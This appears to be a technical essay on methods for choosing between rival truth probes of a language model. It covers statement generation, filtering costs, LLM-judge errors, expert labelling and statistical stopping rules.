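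The best check on all these generators is to search existing text. A program can run a million sentences from encyclopedias, textbooks and forums through the probed model and list those on which the probes disagree, much as Golan and colleagues searched Reddit for controversial pairs. Encyclopedia sentences are mostly true, so the program should also swap names, dates or quantities between similar sentences to produce false ones. If the search finds a family of statements that the generators missed, the researcher has direct evidence of a gap and examples to seed the generators with. The search results also make a better second list for capture-recapture, because existing text is less likely to share a generator's gaps.

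## The cost of filtering candidates and labelling what remains

A generator can write thousands of statements for very little money, but an expert can take several minutes to check whether one of them is true. Filtering is meant to reserve the expert's time for statements whose labels will help choose a probe.

### Prices and the order of the filters

The prices below are estimates for short statements of about 25 tokens, where a token is a word or word fragment:

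| Stage | What it removes | Price per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Nothing | $0.0003 |
| Probe scoring | Statements on which the probes agree | $0.000008 |
| Duplicate check | Repeats of other split statements | Almost nothing |
| Judge | Statements that are vague, have no truth value or cannot be verified | $0.006 |
| Trusted label | Probes that gave the wrong answer | $14 |

The estimates for generation and judging use the prices on Anthropic's *Pricing* page in early October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output, with a 50% discount for requests that don't need an immediate response. The generation estimate assumes one 1,000-token prompt produces 50 statements, and the judging estimate assumes 500 tokens of input and 500 of output per statement. Each web search to check whether a claim can be verified would add one cent.

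Scoring requires running the probed model on each statement. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this takes about 3.5 trillion operations per statement, or roughly a hundredth of a second on an Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year H100 rental cost $2.35 an hour by March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. Short rentals can cost more. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives Amazon's list price as $5.97 an hour. At that price, scoring a thousand statements would cost about two cents.

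The label estimate assumes ten minutes of an expert's time. Mercor, a company that hires experts to evaluate AI systems, advertised average pay of $86 an hour, Fortune (2026) reported in January. At that rate, one label costs about $14, as much as about 2,400 judge calls. A customer would presumably also pay Mercor's margin, and a second expert would double the price.

Probe scoring and judging each consider one statement at a time, so the same statements survive whichever comes first. Only the cost changes. Suppose one filter costs c₁ per statement and passes a share p₁, and another costs c₂ and passes a share p₂. If the pass rates don't depend on the order, running the first filter before the second costs c₁ + p₁c₂ per candidate, and the reverse order costs c₂ + p₂c₁. The first filter should therefore go first if

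c₁ / (1 − p₁) < c₂ / (1 − p₂)

Each side is the cost of removing one statement. If the probes disagree on 3.7% of candidates and the judge accepts a fifth of the statements it is given, removing a statement by scoring costs less than a thousandth of a cent, and removing one by judging costs three quarters of a cent.

In a small search, judging statements before checking whether the probes disagree on them wastes less than a dollar per usable statement. The order matters more when training produces 500,000 statements. Judging all of them would cost $3,000, while judging only the 18,500 on which the probes disagree would cost $111. The order also matters if the judge is a person, since even two minutes of an expert's time costs almost $3.

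The duplicate check compares statements with one another, so the result can depend on when it runs. If it runs after scoring, a program can keep the highest-scoring statement in each group of near-duplicates, as Zhang and colleagues' weighted selection tended to do. That statement may be the most garbled in its group, so the program should hold the others in reserve and send the next one to the judge if the first fails. Running the check after scoring also requires fewer comparisons, since 10,000 candidates form about 50 million pairs, while the 370 that split the probes form only about 68,000.

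### Candidates per usable statement

Let s be the split rate, d the share of split statements that remain after the duplicate check, and v the share of those that the judge accepts. One candidate becomes a usable statement with probability s × d × v, so the average number of candidates per usable statement is

1 / (s × d × v)

Each usable statement takes only 1/v judge calls, because the other filters have already run. All the rates in this illustration are assumptions. The split rates of 3.7% and 40% are borrowed from Perez and colleagues, whose untrained and trained generators provoked offensive replies at those rates.

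| Generator | Split rate | Distinct | Judge accepts | Candidates needed | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 3.7% | 100% | 20% | 135 | 5 |
| Trained, no repetition | 40% | 100% | 20% | 12.5 | 5 |
| Trained, repetitive | 40% | 5% | 20% | 250 | 5 |

If the prompted generator never repeated itself, the trained one would lose its advantage when fewer than about 9% of its split statements were distinct. But prompted generators do repeat themselves. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a prompted model wrote 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only 200 were left once ideas whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one were removed. If only 5% of its output were likewise distinct, the prompted generator in the table would need about 2,700 candidates per usable statement.

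The share of new ideas also kept falling as the model wrote more, until the number of distinct ideas hardly grew. The formula treats d as constant, so a researcher who estimates it from the first few hundred statements will be too optimistic about the next few thousand. A newer study of the same task, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), still found that models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of motivations and methods than people's.

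Adding up the stages gives the cost of a usable statement with its label:

(generation + scoring) / (s × d × v) + judging / v + label

With the prompted generator in the table, each usable statement costs 4 cents for candidates, 3 cents for the judge and $14 for the label. The trained generator without repetition saves less than 4 cents. Even 2,700 candidates cost about 81 cents. Raising the split rate is therefore a weak reason to train a generator, unless the starting rate is extremely low. If one statement in 500 splits the probes, the candidates for each usable statement cost 75 cents. At one in a million they cost $1,500, but the generator would then have almost no successes to train on. A better reason to train one would be that it finds kinds of disagreement that prompting misses.

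### What a judge gets wrong

A judge can accept bad statements or reject good ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends estimating both error rates and correcting for them instead of treating the judge's verdicts as the truth. Let g be the share of good statements among those the judge reads, t the share of good ones it accepts, and f the share of bad ones it accepts. The share of accepted statements that are good is

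g × t / [g × t + (1 − g) × f]

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives realistic acceptance rates for a strict judge. A language model graded answers to legal questions against official answers, and people checked its verdicts. Of every 100 answers, people considered 72 correct and 28 incorrect. The judge accepted 61.2 of the correct ones and 0.9 of the incorrect ones, so t was 85% and f was 3.2%. About 1.4% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

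If most split statements were bad, a larger share of those the judge accepted would be bad too. With g at 20%, that share would be about 13%, even with the same error rates. If f also rose to 20%, the share would be almost half, and each useful label would cost about $28. Training a generator against the judge could raise f like this.

Some of a judge model's errors are random. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, the model Kimi K3 judged four times whether each of the same 100 replies was usable. Although its temperature was set to zero, which is meant to make output repeatable, it accepted 57, 46, 49 and 52 replies, and 18 verdicts varied among the last three passes. Judging a borderline statement several times can average out this noise. On 21 long conversations, the judge also used up its 8,000-token limit on reasoning without giving a verdict. Counting a missing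 verdict as a rejection would probably discard some of the hardest statements.

Repeating the call won't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time, and a different judge may make it too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

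n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For these three judges, the result is 1.4. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a group of six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of the three leading judges was slightly more accurate than that of the mixed group of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), so independence alone is a poor reason to choose a judge.

More reasoning may not remove shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort, and both kinds of judge graded more harshly than people. The cause is uncertain. The judges may have read the instructions too literally, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

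For rival truth probes, these errors matter most when the judge and the generator are similar models. The generator may write a claim about an invented city as if it were real, and the judge may make the same mistake and accept the claim as verifiable. A judge can also reject correct statements. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated less accurate models by passing wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models by marking down right answers that differed from its own.

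That second error can remove the surprising truths that best separate what the probed model represents as true from what people believe. Suppose 80 of 100 good split statements concern well-known misconceptions and 20 concern facts that only specialists know. If the judge accepts 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, the specialist facts fall from 20% of the collection to about 8%. The remaining statements may all be good, but they are no longer a representative sample of the disagreements the search found.

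Giving the judge a source helps. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that compared factual answers with reference answers agreed with a human annotator 98% to 100% of the time. But the strict legal judge also had reference answers, and it still rejected some correct answers that left out detail. A researcher should therefore have a person check random samples of both rejected and accepted statements, and estimate t and f separately for each kind of statement. At two minutes each, checking 100 statements would cost about $290, as much as 20 trusted labels.

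### Statements that people cannot label

A person may be unable to label a statement that has passed every automatic filter. Researchers ran into this problem in early work on algorithms that construct their own queries. Baum and Lang first tested such an algorithm on artificial problems in which the answers came from a known neural network, which could classify any input, however strange.

They later tried the method on handwritten digits, with people supplying the labels. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the algorithm typically constructed something like a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed. The algorithm was looking for the boundary between two digits, where people are least sure what they are seeing.

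This experience seems to conflict with a theoretical result in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) about classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line. If the learner must choose inputs from an existing pool, its error can fall only polynomially with the number of labels, while constructed inputs allow it to fall exponentially. But the result assumes that some available classifier is exactly right and that the labels agree with it, and a blur has no right label. The exponential gain also matters less here, because the researcher is choosing among a few existing probes and doesn't need to locate a precise boundary.

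The probes can confidently disagree even about a statement that an expert finds easy to label, such as the claim that bananas are berries. A disagreement score that favors confident probes helps find such statements, but it measures the probes' uncertainty, not the expert's.

Angluin and colleagues responded to the digit problem by distinguishing a teacher that sometimes answers "I don't know" but is otherwise correct from one that sometimes gives a wrong answer. They proved that if a learner can also check whether its current guess is right, it can efficiently learn from the first teacher any class of rules it can efficiently learn from the second. They left the converse open. Experts labelling statements for truth probes should therefore be able to mark a statement "unclear". This wastes $14 per unclear statement, but a forced guess would count as evidence for one of the probes.

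Experts should also label statements without knowing which probe gave which answer, and should check a source even when they feel sure. An expert who answers from memory may share a popular misconception, and every such mistake would favor the probe that tracks common belief.

### How many labels decide between two probes

Suppose the better of two probes is right on 80% of clear split statements, and the researcher begins with no preference. A label that agrees with probe A is four times as likely if A is the better probe (0.8) as if B is (0.2), so it multiplies the odds in A's favor by four. After a labels that favor A and b that favor B, the odds are

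0.8ᵃ × 0.2ᵇ / (0.2ᵃ × 0.8ᵇ) = 4ᵃ⁻ᵇ

The odds depend only on the difference between the counts, so a lead of three gives odds of 64 to 1 whether the counts are 3 and 0 or 6 and 3. If the researcher labels statements one at a time until either probe leads by three, they will need just under five labels on average.

That number depends heavily on how much better one probe is:

| Better probe is right on | Odds multiply by | Lead for at least 64 to 1 | Average labels | Price |
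|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 2.4 | $35 |
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 4.8 | $69 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 11 | 54 | $770 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 21 | 204 | $2,900 |

The researcher doesn't know in advance which row of the table applies. Someone who assumes the better probe is right on 80% of split statements, and stops at a lead of three, will believe the odds are 64 to 1 that the leading probe is better. If the true figure is 60%, this rule picks the worse probe 23% of the time. Labelling mistakes also weaken the evidence. Even if the 80% assumption is correct, a random 5% of wrong labels reduces the odds at a lead of three from 64 to 1 to 37 to 1.

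DivDis is the closest tested method for using a few labels to choose among classifiers. Lee, Yao and Finn designed it, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), for training data that several rules fit equally well. In their introductory example, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could learn to recognize either the animal or the background. One labeled picture of a cow in the desert would show which it had learned.

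DivDis first trains a network with several outputs, called heads, each of which is a separate classifier. All heads must fit the labeled training data, but their predictions should be statistically independent on unlabeled data from the setting where the classifier will be used. Lee and colleagues chose independent predictions over opposite ones because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another is using the same feature. DivDis then ranks the unlabeled examples by the sum of |fᵢ − fⱼ| over all pairs of heads, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

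In the DivDis experiments, 16 labels were enough to find the better of two heads. In one test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. During training, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the correct rule depended only on the photograph. Labelling the one example on which the heads disagreed most was enough to choose the right head. On two image datasets in which the training labels matched a misleading feature perfectly, DivDis did better with four labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. Choosing examples at random took more labels, because the heads agreed on many of those examples.

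The first stage mattered as much as the labels. One of those datasets contained waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, which was 82.4% for DivDis. When they trained two networks independently and then used labels to pick one, that accuracy was only 36.0%. Both networks had probably learned the background, so neither was a good choice. A researcher whose candidate probes all track common belief would also have no good probe to choose.

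For larger sets of candidates, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, introduced a method that uses classifiers' agreements and disagreements to choose which example to label next. After each label, it updates the probability that each classifier is the best. Across 26 benchmark tasks, it needed more than 70% fewer labels than the previous best method to find the best classifier.

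Both methods chose from existing unlabeled data, which gives them an advantage over a generator. In DivDis, the unlabeled examples came from the setting where the chosen head would be used, so its performance on them was direct evidence of how well it would perform there. A generator's statements may be very different from those the probe will later be used on.

### Why a win on searched statements may not hold elsewhere

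A search for disagreement finds the better probe's rare errors along with the worse probe's common ones. It may over-represent the rare errors if they produce larger gaps between the probes or are easier to write about.

Suppose a large collection of ordinary text contains 1,000 clear split statements. Probe A is right on 900 of them, and probe B is right on the other 100, all of which contain quantities written out in words. Because A's errors on these quantities are extremely confident, the search picks each of those 100 statements 20 times as often as each of the others. B will then be right on about 69% of the labeled statements. With enough labels, the researcher will be almost certain that B is better, although A is right on 90% of the split statements in the collection.

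*I Am Going MAD* (2020) proposed comparing image classifiers by labeling the pictures on which they disagree most, and treating a classifier as worse if it is easier to prove wrong. In the example above, A is easier to prove wrong but is still the better probe for ordinary text. Phang and colleagues showed how much selecting test questions can distort a comparison. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the questions that were easy for a strong model were removed, no model scored above 45%, and the scores were so close that a few questions could change the ranking.

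When the statements come from a fixed collection, a researcher can correct for how they were selected. *Active Testing* (2021) points out that choosing examples based on a model's behavior biases the measurement of its accuracy, and that this bias is far more harmful in testing than in training. It corrects the bias by choosing examples at random with known, unequal probabilities and giving less weight to those more likely to be chosen. In the example above, each statement about quantities would count one twentieth as much as the others, which brings A's estimated accuracy back to 90%. In experiments in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), estimates with this kind of weighting had almost no bias, while an unweighted estimate was biased.

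The correction is hard to apply when a generator writes the statements. The researcher can calculate how likely the generator was to write a statement, but not how often similar statements will come up when the probe is in use. Weighting by the reference model's probabilities would estimate accuracy only on the reference model's own output.

A control sample of existing sentences avoids the problem. Running the probes on a million sentences of the kind that the chosen probe will assess costs about $8 at the earlier rate. If the probes disagree on one in 500, there will be 2,000 to choose from. The researcher should draw the control sample from these at random, without favoring large gaps between the probes' scores, and include enough false statements that a probe can't score well by classifying everything as true. Twenty labels would cost about $290. If A is right on 18 of the 20, its true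 accuracy on such disagreements is probably between 70% and 97%, which is imprecise but enough to contradict a result that favors B.

When the two sets of labels disagree, the control sample is the better guide to ordinary use. The searched statements still reveal a weakness in A. This would matter more if a developer planned to use A as a reward in training, because the model being trained could find the same weakness the generator did.

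Spreading the labels over different reasons for disagreement gives further protection. If results for labels that share a reason correlate at 0.5, ten of those labels count as only 1.8 independent ones under the formula for judges. A researcher could limit each reason to three or four labels and report its results separately. In the example, the separate results would show that B wins only on quantities.

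The researcher should also fix a stopping rule before labeling begins. If the two probes are equally good, labeling until one leads by three will still always produce a winner, after only nine labels on average. A limit of 20 labels hardly helps, because one probe would still win 92% of the time. The odds of 64 to 1 compare only the possibilities that A is much better and that B is much better.

The calculation changes if the probes might be equally good, in which case each label favors A with probability 0.5. Compared with this possibility, a label favoring A multiplies the odds that A is right on 80% of split statements by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and a label against A multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A score of 3–0 then gives odds of only about 4 to 1 that A is better rather than equally good, and 6–3 gives about 1 to 1, although A leads by three in both cases.

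The researcher could instead stop when these odds reach 20 to 1 for either probe, for example at a score of 7–0, 9–1 or 11–2. If the probes are equally good and the labels are independent, the chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 for a particular probe is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks. If one probe is right on 80% of the statements, the rule needs about 17 labels on average, which cost roughly $250. The researcher should still set an upper limit, such as 40 labels, after which they report that neither probe has won.
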